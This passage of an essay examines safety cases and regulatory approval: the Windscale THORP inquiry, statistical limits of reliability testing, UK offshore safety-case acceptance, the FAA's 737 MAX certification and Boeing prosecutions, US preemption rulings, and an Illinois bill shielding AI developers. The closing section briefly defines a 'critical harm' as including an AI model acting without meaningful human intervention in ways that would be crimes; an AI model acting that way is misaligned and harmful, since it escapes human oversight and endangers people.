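David Pearce, an economist who led a study of the inquiry, agreed that no procedure could resolve a clash of values and that somebody would have to lose. He still thought the inquiry had failed, because Parker's report left out much of the objectors' case for a society with low economic growth. These positions are consistent, though Greenhalgh disagrees, because a report that Parliament uses to choose between two visions of the future should describe both. Pearce suggested that inquiry panels include people of differing views, who could submit conflicting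 advice.

The votes in Parliament are the best evidence against Wynne's description. Shore told members openly that they were deciding about much more than a building, and they voted on the record. Wynne's description would have fitted much better if a minister had simply approved the plant and cited Parker's findings. Even so, the government and the main opposition party both relied heavily on Parker's report, and members had two debates to consider what he had studied for 100 days.

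THORP started work in 1994. Britain shut its prototype fast breeder reactor the same year and never built a commercial one. In 2005 staff discovered that about 83 cubic meters of dissolved fuel had leaked from a broken pipe over several months. A steel-lined cell contained the fuel and nobody was hurt, but the company's own investigation blamed a design error for the leak and complacency for the delay in noticing it. The plant closed in 2018, and in 2025 the government decided to prepare its stock of civil plutonium for disposal instead of using it as fuel.

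This record doesn't show who was right in 1977. THORP earned money from foreign customers, and the worst accidents the objectors feared did not happen. But their claim that Britain would probably never need the plutonium has held up well.

### How much a test can prove

At the inquiry, a witness named Shorthouse argued that BNFL could not safely go straight from a miniature pilot plant to full size. BNFL planned to test full-size equipment with uranium only, which would not show how intense radiation affected the chemicals. Gordon Thompson, an engineer who admitted in *Proof of Evidence* (1977) that he had no direct experience of safety analysis, compared BNFL's information with what a full accident analysis might have contained. Parker accepted the assurances of BNFL's designer, noting that nuclear inspectors would check the final design before the plant could operate.

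For some equipment, no test could be long enough to settle whether it is safe enough. Aviation regulators commonly require that a critical aircraft system fail no more than once in a billion hours. Suppose such a system runs for *n* hours without a failure. If its true failure rate is *r* per hour, the chance of this happening is *e* to the power −*rn*, which is about 5% when *rn* is 3. A failure rate higher than 3/*n* would therefore have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 3/*n*.

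Lowering that limit to one failure per billion hours requires 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running side by side, the test would take 340 years. One billion hours, or 114,000 years, would not be enough, because a system with three times the allowed failure rate would still pass 5% of the time.

In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), the sociologist of technology John Downer explains that engineers get around this with backups, and he calls the result a mix of tests and models. If each of two identical units fails about once in 31,600 hours, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in a billion. Running eleven units for a year without a failure would be enough to support the figure for a single unit.

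Like the propane tank calculation, this one assumes that failures are independent. If only 1% of failures affected both units at once, the pair would fail about once in 3 million hours, roughly 300 times too often. To show that shared failures happen less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need the same 340,000 years of testing that they added the second unit to avoid. Backup generators at Fukushima failed this way in 2011.

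Downer also raises what philosophers call the problem of relevance, the difficulty of knowing whether a test resembles the real world in every way that matters. To find out whether a jet engine can survive hitting birds, testers run it at full power and fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still argue about the species, number and speed of birds the test should use.

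For most machines, such doubts matter little. Downer quotes the historian Edward Constant, who observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time". But even small doubts matter for a claim of one failure in a billion hours. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the analysts overlooked a flaw that causes a failure every million hours, that possibility alone adds an expected one failure per billion hours, which is the entire claimed rate.

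### Jetliners and reactors

Yet jetliners are about as reliable as regulators predict, and airlines fly enough of them for anyone to check. Downer attributes the accuracy of these predictions to experience with earlier designs rather than to the tests and calculations in the official paperwork. Manufacturers change their designs very slowly, adopting a new material or control system only after the armed forces have used it for decades. They also investigate every crash closely and correct the faults they find. For example, jetliners have had rounded windows since the 1950s, when two Comets broke up because of cracks at the corners of square ones. When regulators approve a new model, they are in effect judging that it closely resembles older models with a known record.

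Downer uses Concorde to show what happens without that record. Concorde was a radically new design. It had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, while the Boeing 737 made about 232 million flights over the same period. He concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary jetliners, but this evidence is weak by his own standards. One crash in 50,000 flights is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in 9,000 to one in 2 million, so it doesn't quite rule out that Concorde was as safe as other jetliners of its day.

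In Downer's view, reactors are all closer to Concorde. About 400 were operating in 2011. Even if every one had run since the mid-1950s without a break or an accident, they would have accumulated about 200 million hours, a fifteenth of the 3 billion needed. They also differ in type, generation and site, so one reactor's record is limited evidence about another's. Downer cites an estimate of one serious meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, about 38 times the rate of one in a billion hours. The industry replies that reactors such as Chernobyl were too different to count. Downer answers that, by the same logic, their accident-free years shouldn't count either. *Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024) also applies the argument to deep-sea drilling and nuclear deterrence.

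Specialists in reactor risk have good replies to parts of this argument. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for severe damage to a reactor core is one event in 10,000 reactor-years, which is much less demanding than one in a billion hours. By the same rule, supporting the benchmark would take 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. The world's reactors had accumulated about 20,000 by the mid-2020s, but with several meltdowns. Operating experience can therefore test the benchmark, though so far it does not support it for the world's reactors taken together.

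Analysts also use the calculations to find weak points. The first big American study, published in 1975, found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break that had preoccupied regulators. In 1979 a small leak, made worse by operators, partly melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. An official review in 1978 had concluded that the study's methods were useful but that it had greatly understated its uncertainty. These findings support using risk assessment to find hazards, but not to prove that a reactor meets a numerical risk target.

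### When a procedure can fairly end a dispute

BNFL needed an answer. Friends of the Earth wanted to wait at least ten years, but used fuel would have kept accumulating, and the company would have had to store it. Wynne himself cites the judge Richard Eggleston's point that courts have to stop searching for the truth at some stage, or no case would ever end. So remaining doubt is no objection to a formal approval.

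People who lose a dispute should be able to see what decided it. The vote on 15 May 1978 was fair in this sense, because everyone knew that elected politicians had made the choice and voters could hold them accountable for it. Parker was also open about the dispute over the pilot plant. He named the engineers on each side, gave his reasons for believing one of them and said who would check later. His finding about public hostility was less open, because it didn't show how much hostility would have been enough to change the outcome.

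A reliability figure can hide doubt more thoroughly, since few people outside the field know how little testing could support it. A regulator who accepts a new reactor could say that its analysis found no unacceptable weakness, that the backups are sound, and that nobody can verify the predicted accident rate. That approval would still allow the reactor to operate, but opponents could argue that the remaining risk is too high, and the regulator could not tell them that science had settled the matter.

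How officials describe risk affects how they plan for accidents. In 1957 American officials studied what a major reactor accident would do to the people nearby. Downer argues that after a 1975 study put the odds of such an accident very low, officials stopped taking the possibility seriously, and evacuation plans came to assume small leaks. If officials had admitted that the odds were unverifiable, they would have had a reason to plan for a large leak.

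## Who is responsible after a reviewer accepts a safety case

If a reviewer accepts a safety case while doubts remain, British offshore law still makes the duty holder answer for those doubts when an accident happens. But acceptance can affect how hard the writer and the reviewer look for hazards, and whom the public blames after an accident.

### What British regulators mean by acceptance

According to HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, a circular for its offshore inspectors, acceptance is a matter of professional judgment and "does not mean that the installation is safe". HSE judges only whether the operator's approach could work.

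An inspector can accept a case that contains all the information the law requires, makes the demonstrations the regulations call for, and shows no more than trivial breaches of safety law. A more serious breach need not prevent acceptance if the case includes a plan to correct it. A demonstration is deficient if, for example, the search for major hazards was too poor to base decisions on or the operator could reasonably do more to reduce the risk. "Demonstrate" here means show, not prove, and HSE wants inspectors to rely more on professional judgment than on extensive scrutiny.

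HSE also tells inspectors that "No verification is involved" in acceptance. Its specialists may question the operator and visit a new platform, as Wilkinson described, but they base their decision on the document and the operator's answers. HSE therefore treats an intentionally misleading safety case as a serious offence.

Suppose similar rules covered the propane tank, and the company wrote in its safety case that the two level sensors had separate power supplies. By accepting the case, the regulator would have judged a tank with two separately powered sensors good enough. If the sensors actually shared a supply, that judgment would not apply to the real tank, and the company would be breaking the law by running a different tank from the one it described.

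HSE wrote the circular for the 2005 regulations, which still apply in internal waters such as estuaries. Elsewhere, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* have replaced them, but the basic arrangement is the same. HSE explains the 2015 regulations in its guide L154.

The duty to manage the risk stays with the operator because the operator creates it. HSE defines a duty holder this way and gives it primary responsibility for managing the risk. The operator also knows the platform and has people on it every night, whereas the regulator visits occasionally. If acceptance transferred the duty, the operator would have a strong reason to get the safety case accepted and much less reason to worry about the platform afterwards.

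Operators cannot easily pass the duty to anyone else either. According to the circular, a company appointed as operator remains the operator even if it pays another firm to run the whole installation. It can't simply trust a specialist contractor's expertise, and its safety case has to show how it would notice the contractor's failures. The independent verifier who examines critical equipment has no duties under the 2005 regulations, because running an effective verification scheme is the operator's job. (The 2015 regulations do give operators a defense if an outside firm caused a breach of the verification rules and the operator took all reasonable precautions.)

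HSE still has some responsibility. Its *Permissioning and licensing* lists acceptance, along with consents and licenses, as a way of giving permission for hazardous work. Inspectors should refuse a case if the operator could reasonably do more, so acceptance implies that HSE saw no further measures it should require. After an explosion, few people would excuse HSE on the grounds that it had only accepted a document.

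American law also leaves the duty with the manufacturer, and it protects the reviewer from lawsuits. After a fire in a lavatory killed most of the people on a Boeing 707 in 1973, the airline and victims' families sued the US government for certifying an aircraft whose waste bin allegedly broke fire rules. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that they could not sue over how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose to check manufacturers' work. The manufacturer had to meet the rules, and the FAA only policed compliance. (Whether the FAA's approval helps a manufacturer that passengers sue is a separate question.)

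### When two checks find less than one

Even if legal responsibility does not change, the organizations that write and review a safety case may each leave some of the work of finding hazards to the other. The writer may check the case less thoroughly because an expert will review it, and the reviewer may do the same because an expert wrote it.

An engineer with one week left before the deadline will sensibly spend it on whatever nobody else is likely to check. A reviewer with 300 pages to read will skim the chapter on wiring if its author has installed propane tanks for 20 years. Each is making a reasonable guess about the other, and both can be wrong.

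In a hypothetical plant with 100 hazards, a writer who knows that nobody will check the safety case misses 10. A writer who relies on a reviewer misses 20. The reviewer, who relies on the writer, catches only two of those 20. That leaves 18 hazards undetected, compared with 10 without a review.

| Hazards still missed, out of 100 | No review | Reviewer catches 10% | Reviewer catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
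| Writer who works as if alone | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Writer who counts on the review | 20 | 18 | 4 |

So the review makes things worse unless the reviewer catches more than half of what the relaxed writer missed.

QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading it, an extreme example of a reviewer relying on the writer. An outside evaluator of an AI model would be in a similar position if it took the developer's account of the model on trust.

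Review can also make a writer more careful, since one who expects an embarrassing rejection may work harder than one whom nobody will check. If the prospect of a tough review cut the writer's misses from 10 to 6, and the reviewer caught half of those, only 3 would remain. The effect of review therefore depends heavily on how tough the writer expects the reviewer to be. A regulator can encourage this care by checking some parts of each case in depth without announcing which, so that the writer can't safely leave any part to the reviewer.

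### Why aviation regulators judge people

That remedy requires a reviewer who understands the system well enough to check it. Downer (2009) argues in *Watching the Watchmaker* that the FAA, which certifies new aircraft designs in the United States, usually lacks that understanding.

His example is again the test in which engineers fire birds into a running jet engine. The birds must hit the engine where it is most vulnerable, so somebody has to decide where that is. It is usually the front edge of a fan blade, but it could be the root or the tip, depending on the blade. The FAA's test speed is 200 knots, although aircraft may fly at 250 knots at low altitude, because the FAA thinks a slower bird puts more stress on the blade. The airline pilots' union doubted this. Settling such questions takes engineers who know that particular blade, and most of them work for the manufacturer.

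The FAA has long deputized manufacturers' employees. The manufacturer pays these "designees," who typically have 15 to 20 years' experience and oversee tests and calculations on the FAA's behalf. Congress first authorized the practice in the 1920s. Between 1980 and 1992, the ratio of designees to FAA certification staff rose from about 3:1 to 11:1. In 1993 congressional auditors concluded that designees were doing 90 to 95% of the regulatory work. When Boeing developed a new flight management computer for the 747-400, the FAA delegated nearly all the certification because its staff didn't know the system well enough to comment on the tests.

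In Downer's account, the FAA then judges the engineers, which it is able to do. Its staff talk constantly with people in the industry and learn who is careful, who is honest and who cares mostly about promotion. If respected engineers have serious doubts about a design, the FAA will probably hear about it. Downer calls this "second-order" regulation, and he found something similar in interviews with British defense and oil regulators. One regulator said he wouldn't trust some parts of an organization to program a fruit machine, but that other parts were fine for safety-critical work.

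The obvious objection is that the designees answer to both the manufacturer and the regulator. Several official reviews have dismissed it, mainly because manufacturers want safe aircraft too. After a run of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, for example, airlines canceled options to buy the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, and the company eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds this argument credible but incomplete. A manufacturer's survival may depend on a new model, which is bound to affect how much risk it tolerates, and an engineer is not the most impartial judge of a system he helped to build. But he thinks the criticism is largely beside the point, because the government would need an organization comparable to Boeing to check Boeing's work, and nobody has proposed a realistic alternative to designees.

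Downer's main complaint is that the FAA lets the public believe it examines aircraft. In 1990 an FAA manager told a safety conference that the agency "does not and cannot serve as a guarantor of aviation safety". But in 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, the head of the FAA testified that "when we say an airline is safe to fly, it is safe to fly".

If Downer is right, FAA certification is evidence about the manufacturer's engineers, and only indirectly about the aircraft. It can be good evidence, but only if the FAA chooses and knows those engineers and they are free to tell it about problems.

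### What the FAA knew about the 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 as an update of a jet that first flew in 1967. Its new engines were larger and sat farther forward, so the nose tended to rise in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

Boeing first described MCAS to the FAA as a system that worked only in rare high-speed maneuvers. It activated only when the plane had both a steep angle to the oncoming air and a high g-force, and it could move the tail surface by only 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, Boeing's engineers extended it to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty angle sensor could now set it off just after takeoff, and it could start again seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

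The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA formal certification documents describing the change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but the engineers responsible for certification and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need did not.

Boeing was selling the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly after a short computer course, and it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions. In November 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, encountered the expanded MCAS in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". According to facts Boeing later admitted, he did not correct what he had told the FAA. The FAA's training officials then agreed to leave MCAS out of their report,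 and most pilots had never heard of it when the first aircraft crashed.

The FAA had let Boeing's own deputized staff approve the safety assessment that covered MCAS. Since 2009, Boeing had worked under a newer system than the one Downer described. Under the newer system, Boeing rather than the FAA chose these staff, and they answered to Boeing managers. This weakened the part of the process that Downer considered most useful. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of the deputized employees who responded perceived potential "undue pressure".

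The assessment assumed that pilots would recognize a false MCAS activation and respond within about four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic", but congressional investigators found no sign that Boeing told the FAA. The four-second figure followed FAA guidance, so Boeing could treat it as settled by the regulator, while the FAA relied on Boeing to check whether it held for this aircraft. Boeing and the FAA relied on each other much as in the invented example, but here Boeing also held back what it knew.

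Downer argues in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that outsiders could never fully audit or enforce the practices that make jetliners reliable. For example, regulators can demand more scrutiny of a new design than of a light modification, but they can't perfectly define what counts as a light modification. Regulators certified the 737 MAX as a variant of the old 737, and Downer traces its crashes to avoidable design shortcomings.

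### The estimate after the first crash

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add pilot instructions to their manuals, and Boeing began rewriting the software.

In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that if nobody fixed the MAX's software, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every three years. They assumed a fleet of about 4,800 aircraft flying for 45 years. If each aircraft flies about 3,000 hours a year, that rate is more than 20 times the usual limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. A congressional committee made the estimate public a year later.

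The FAA reasoned that the fix would arrive long before most of the crashes it expected could happen. With roughly 350 aircraft in service, its estimate implied a chance of only about 1 in 100 of another crash in the next four and a half months. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed within that time, on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. It is much more likely that the estimate was too low than that the FAA was extremely unlucky. One crash early in the life of a small fleet already suggested that the rate could be far higher, and the pilots' new instructions evidently did not help as much as the FAA had hoped.

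### Whom the courts held answerable

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two of its employees had intentionally misled the FAA about MCAS. The same day, the department filed an agreement to defer prosecution, in which Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts charged and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion. Only $244 million of that was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest went to airlines.

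Prosecutors charged Boeing with deceiving the FAA, not with designing software, MCAS, that relied on a single sensor. The Fifth Circuit's ruling in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS, which makes the deception look like the cause. An engineer could just as well blame the design. Prosecuting deception suits a system in which the regulator depends on what the manufacturer tells it. But if Boeing had told the FAA everything and the FAA had still approved MCAS, prosecutors could not have brought this charge, even though the aircraft would have been just as dangerous.

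Forkner was the only person prosecutors took to trial. His lawyers said that engineers had not told him about the change and that Boeing was using him as a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's former chief executive, paid $1 million that year to settle a civil complaint that he had misled investors about the MAX. No FAA official who had delegated the work or let the MAX keep flying faced charges.

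The Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* recounts the case against the company, which went on for years. In October 2022 the trial judge, Reed O'Connor, ruled that the conspiracy had directly harmed the people who died, so their families had rights as representatives of crime victims. Boeing pleaded not guilty the following January, despite its earlier admission. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another MAX in flight, two days before the deferral period ended. That May the department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an effective program to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the terms in December 2024, partly because they gave the court too little say in choosing an independent monitor.

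In May 2025, under a new administration, the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute Boeing. The company promised to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and Fortune (2025) reports that the deal let it choose its own compliance consultant. Judge Reed O'Connor wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", according to FlightGlobal. He still dismissed the case in November 2025 because he thought he had no power to refuse.

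The appeals court left the dismissal standing on 31 March 2026. It concluded that the law on victims' rights gives families no "unlimited right" to appeal when prosecutors drop a case (Insurance Journal, 2026). The families then asked the full court to review the decision (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). They have had more success in civil court. Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in 2021, so juries decide only how much it owes. By August 2026 a federal jury in Illinois had awarded $29 million to the family of one victim, a United Nations engineer (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

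FAA approval did not shield Boeing from paying, and the main responsibility stayed with the company, as the law provides. But only Boeing has paid for the certification failures themselves, and no court has convicted anyone.

### A regulator with something to defend

Congress and the press blamed the FAA almost as much as Boeing. A regulator in that position wants to prevent the next accident, but it also wants to show that its approval was reasonable, and these aims conflict.

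The FAA's response to the Ethiopian crash looks like an example of an agency wanting to defend its approval. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, and European regulators followed the next day. On the evening of 12 March, the acting head of the FAA said its review gave no basis for grounding the aircraft. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, citing new satellite data that showed the two crashed flights had behaved alike. The FAA said it acts on data, and it may well have been sincere. But it had already seen one MCAS crash and had its own estimate of 15 more. An agency that had never certified the aircraft would have found it easier to treat a second crash as enough reason to ground it.

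HSE could face a similar conflict offshore, because it accepts safety cases and also prosecutes operators. If it prosecutes an operator over a control that was too weak, the operator's lawyers can ask why HSE accepted that control. The conflict is milder when the operator departed from its accepted case, since HSE never accepted what the operator did. Wilkinson thought most accidents involved such departures.

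Blame can also make a regulator stricter. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months, and in 2019 it stopped letting Boeing sign the final airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA back the power to approve the individual engineers who act on its behalf. After a panel blew out of a MAX in 2024, the agency capped how many Boeing could build each month. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume signing certificates in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors signing in the other weeks.

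## Safety documents as a defense in court and in legislation

Boeing had to pay despite FAA approval, but for some other American products official approval can end an injured person's lawsuit before a jury hears it. Whether it does depends partly on how closely officials examined the product and partly on whether the company could have made it safer without asking them first. In 2026 an Illinois senator proposed legal protection for AI developers that publish safety documents.

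### Negligence and the compliance defense

Most American lawsuits over injuries rest on state law, and many allege negligence. To prove negligence, the injured person must show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to provide it, and caused the injury as a result.

Courts often decide what care is reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Learned Hand, a federal judge, wrote this comparison in 1947 as *B* < *PL*. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. An American court using Hand's formula would not fault the propane company for leaving out the third level sensor, which cost twice as much as the harm it would prevent, but a British regulator applying ALARP might.

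A defendant can't escape liability merely by showing that everyone else was equally careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. Kierans and colleagues think the same reasoning gives voluntary AI standards some legal force, since a court can treat them as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do.

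Breaking a safety rule usually comes close to proving a company's negligence, but following the rule is only some evidence of care. A company that uses the *compliance defense* argues that it took enough care because it met official requirements. In most states the jury can reject this argument. Jurors might decide that the rule was out of date, or that the inspector never looked at the part that failed.

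*Preemption* is the rule, under the US Constitution, that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Some federal statutes also expressly forbid states to add requirements of their own. The Supreme Court counts a jury's verdict as a state requirement, since a company that has to pay damages over its warning label must change the label or keep paying. If a suit would impose a requirement that such a statute does not, the judge dismisses it before a jury can decide it.

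### Four Supreme Court rulings

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) concerned a pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the pacemaker's signal to the heart. In 1982 its manufacturer, Medtronic, told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the lead was "substantially equivalent" to devices already on sale, and the agency agreed within two months. Such a check took the FDA about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for a full review of a high-risk device. The agency also told Medtronic that its finding was not an endorsement of the lead's safety.

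Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed in 1990, and her doctor thought a defective lead was the likely cause. Federal law forbids states to impose requirements on medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, but the Supreme Court let her sue the manufacturer because the FDA had not set any requirements specific to the lead.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that federal law barred Charles Riegel and his wife from suing over the design and label of a balloon catheter that had been through the FDA's full review. Riegel's doctor had put the catheter into a badly calcified artery, although the label advised against this, and inflated it to 10 atmospheres, above the label's limit of eight. It burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. The Court reasoned that the FDA had judged the design reasonably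 safe and then prohibited any change that would affect safety without its permission, so a New York jury could not require a different catheter.

That protection covers few devices. In 2005 the FDA gave full approval to 32 devices and cleared 3,148 others by comparison with older ones. Patients can also still sue a company that broke the FDA's own rules, although *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, reports that lower courts have disagreed about which suits qualify. Full approval does not mean low risk, because the FDA weighs dangers against benefits. It once approved a heart pump for children with failing hearts although fewer than half of those who used it survived.

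The musician Diana Levine lost her forearm after a clinic treated her for a migraine in April 2000. A physician assistant injected the antinausea drug Phenergan directly into a vein, a method called IV push. Some of the drug reached an artery and caused gangrene. A drip would have removed almost all of this risk, but the label did not tell clinicians to use one.

The FDA approved Phenergan in 1955 and its label several times after that, but it paid little attention to IV push, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). In 1987 the agency suggested new wording about arteries, and the manufacturer, Wyeth, submitted a label that used it. The FDA did not respond, and in 1996 it told Wyeth to keep the existing text. At least 20 amputations similar to Levine's had occurred since the 1960s. The trial judge told jurors that they could consider Wyeth's compliance with FDA requirements,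 but that compliance did not prove the warnings adequate. They awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the court reduced because she had already settled with the clinic.

The Court upheld the verdict by six votes to three. Congress had written no preemption clause for prescription drugs, and FDA rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning immediately and seek approval afterwards. In the Court's view, the manufacturer, not the FDA, had the main responsibility for the label.

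In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, decided on 25 June 2026, the Supreme Court reached the opposite result. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury found that the label should have warned him and awarded him $1.25 million. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded since 1991 that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, was not likely to cause cancer. It kept that view after the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen, and regulators in several other countries agreed with the EPA.

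The Court held, by seven votes to two, that pesticide law barred the suit. Monsanto had to sell Roundup with the label the EPA had approved, so a state could not penalize the company for leaving something off it.

The justices disagreed mainly about whether the EPA's approval was itself a legal requirement. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, thought the requirement was the statute's general rule that labels carry adequate warnings, which Missouri law also demands. She noted that the EPA's rules on precautionary statements list acute dangers such as poisoning but do not mention cancer, and that the statute bars companies from using registration as a defense to offenses under it. The majority replied that a cancer warning is plainly a statement about a hazard and so needs EPA approval, and that the provision about offenses applies only when the EPA itself takes action. Nearly all the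 lower courts to consider the question had sided with plaintiffs like Durnell. According to WPLN's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability*, experts said a ruling for the company could greatly narrow its liability in tens of thousands of pending cases.

| Case | How deep the official review was | Did it tie the company to one version? | Did it bar the suit? |
|---|---|---|---|
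| *Lohr* (1996), pacemaker lead | Comparison with older devices, about 20 hours on average | No | No |
| *Riegel* (2008), balloon catheter | Full safety review, about 1,200 hours on average | Yes | Yes |
| *Wyeth* (2009), antinausea drug | Full drug approval, but little attention to this danger | No, the company could add warnings | No |
| *Durnell* (2026), weedkiller | Repeated reviews of this danger over three decades | Yes | Yes |

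In the two suits that failed, officials had examined the product for safety and then required the company to keep to the version they examined. This outcome is reasonable, because a company should not have to pay damages for using the only label the law allows. An accepted British offshore safety case binds the operator in a similar way, but the operator is still responsible for accidents. Aircraft makers are closer to Wyeth's position. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled that FAA certification of an aircraft engine did not bar a widow's suit over its design.

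The courts look at the kind of review the law prescribes and much less at how well officials carried it out. Keller, who argued Durnell's case, told the justices that the FDA gets "a lot more rigorous, upfront data" than the EPA, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court split over Roundup cancer warning lawsuit* (2026). A federal appeals court had also thrown out the EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate. Neither point changed the result. The ruling settled only that a state jury cannot decide what Roundup's label should have said about cancer, which is procedural closure in Beauchamp's terms. It did not settle whether Roundup causes cancer, though many people will think it did.

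### When judges accept written policies as proof

Judges can also defer to an organization's own paperwork even when no regulator has approved it. In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman and colleagues (2011) studied this in employment law, using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on job discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They checked whether each judge took the existence of a formal structure, such as a complaints procedure, as a sign that the employer had treated people fairly.

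Over the 35 years studied, judges increasingly accepted employers' policies and offices as evidence of compliance. They were most likely to do so when plaintiffs had little power and when the legal question depended on something about the organization that nobody could observe directly. Edelman and colleagues call their explanation "legal endogeneity". Employers respond to a vague law by setting up policies and offices, these come to be seen as compliance, and judges then adopt the employers' idea of compliance as the law's.

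A follow-up analysis, *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such structures without examining them. Deference may have caused these wins, but judges who had already decided for the employer might also have cited its policies as a supporting reason. Both studies used written opinions, which leave out the many disputes that people settle or drop.

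I think the finding applies only partly to safety. Discrimination suits often depend on an employer's motives, which nobody can see. Experts can examine a burst catheter, however, and Levine's jury could weigh evidence of 20 earlier amputations against the label's approval history. But some safety disputes are about whether a company had an adequate system for managing a rare risk, and the conditions that Edelman and colleagues identified do apply to those. A judge who can't assess a developer's tests may find it much easier to note that the developer has a safety framework and followed it.

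### The Illinois shield

An Illinois bill would have turned something like that deference into a rule. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February. It covered developers of any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations or $100 million worth of computing. Such a developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published two documents. The first, a safety and security protocol, would summarize how the company tests for dangers, what thresholds it uses and what safeguards it takes. The second, a transparency report, would summarize the results for a particular model.

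A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model had to have contributed either by materially helping someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

The conditions were light. Nobody had to accept the documents or even read them, and the developer could redact them to protect trade secrets or security. The developer had to follow its protocol only until it released the model, although the protocol also had to describe how the company would monitor the model afterwards. If the developer did not reasonably foresee that a new model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated in a similar way, it needed no new documents. A company with its own protocol could also qualify by accepting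 the European Union's safety requirements for the largest models, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing, though the agency did not have to approve anything.

In return, SB 3444 would have protected the developer from liability for negligence, the usual ground for suing over a careless mistake. A reckless company knows of a serious danger and goes ahead anyway, while a negligent one doesn't know of the danger but should have. Most of the people who signed off the Nimrod safety case believed the aircraft was safe, so their failures look more like negligence than recklessness. The bill would therefore have protected companies from liability for the kind of errors a good safety case is meant to catch.

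The thresholds also had the odd result that a negligent developer could owe less for causing more deaths. If a court awarded $10 million per death, a developer whose model killed 99 people in one of the specified ways would owe $990 million, but would owe nothing if the model killed 100.

OpenAI supported SB 3444. Caitlin Niedermeyer, from its global affairs team, testified in favor and argued that a "patchwork" of state rules would be worse than a federal framework (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic preferred another Illinois bill, which would have required public safety plans and made developers liable for some injuries to children.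 Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are normally liable for the harm they cause whatever their state of mind, a much stricter standard than the one in SB 3444.

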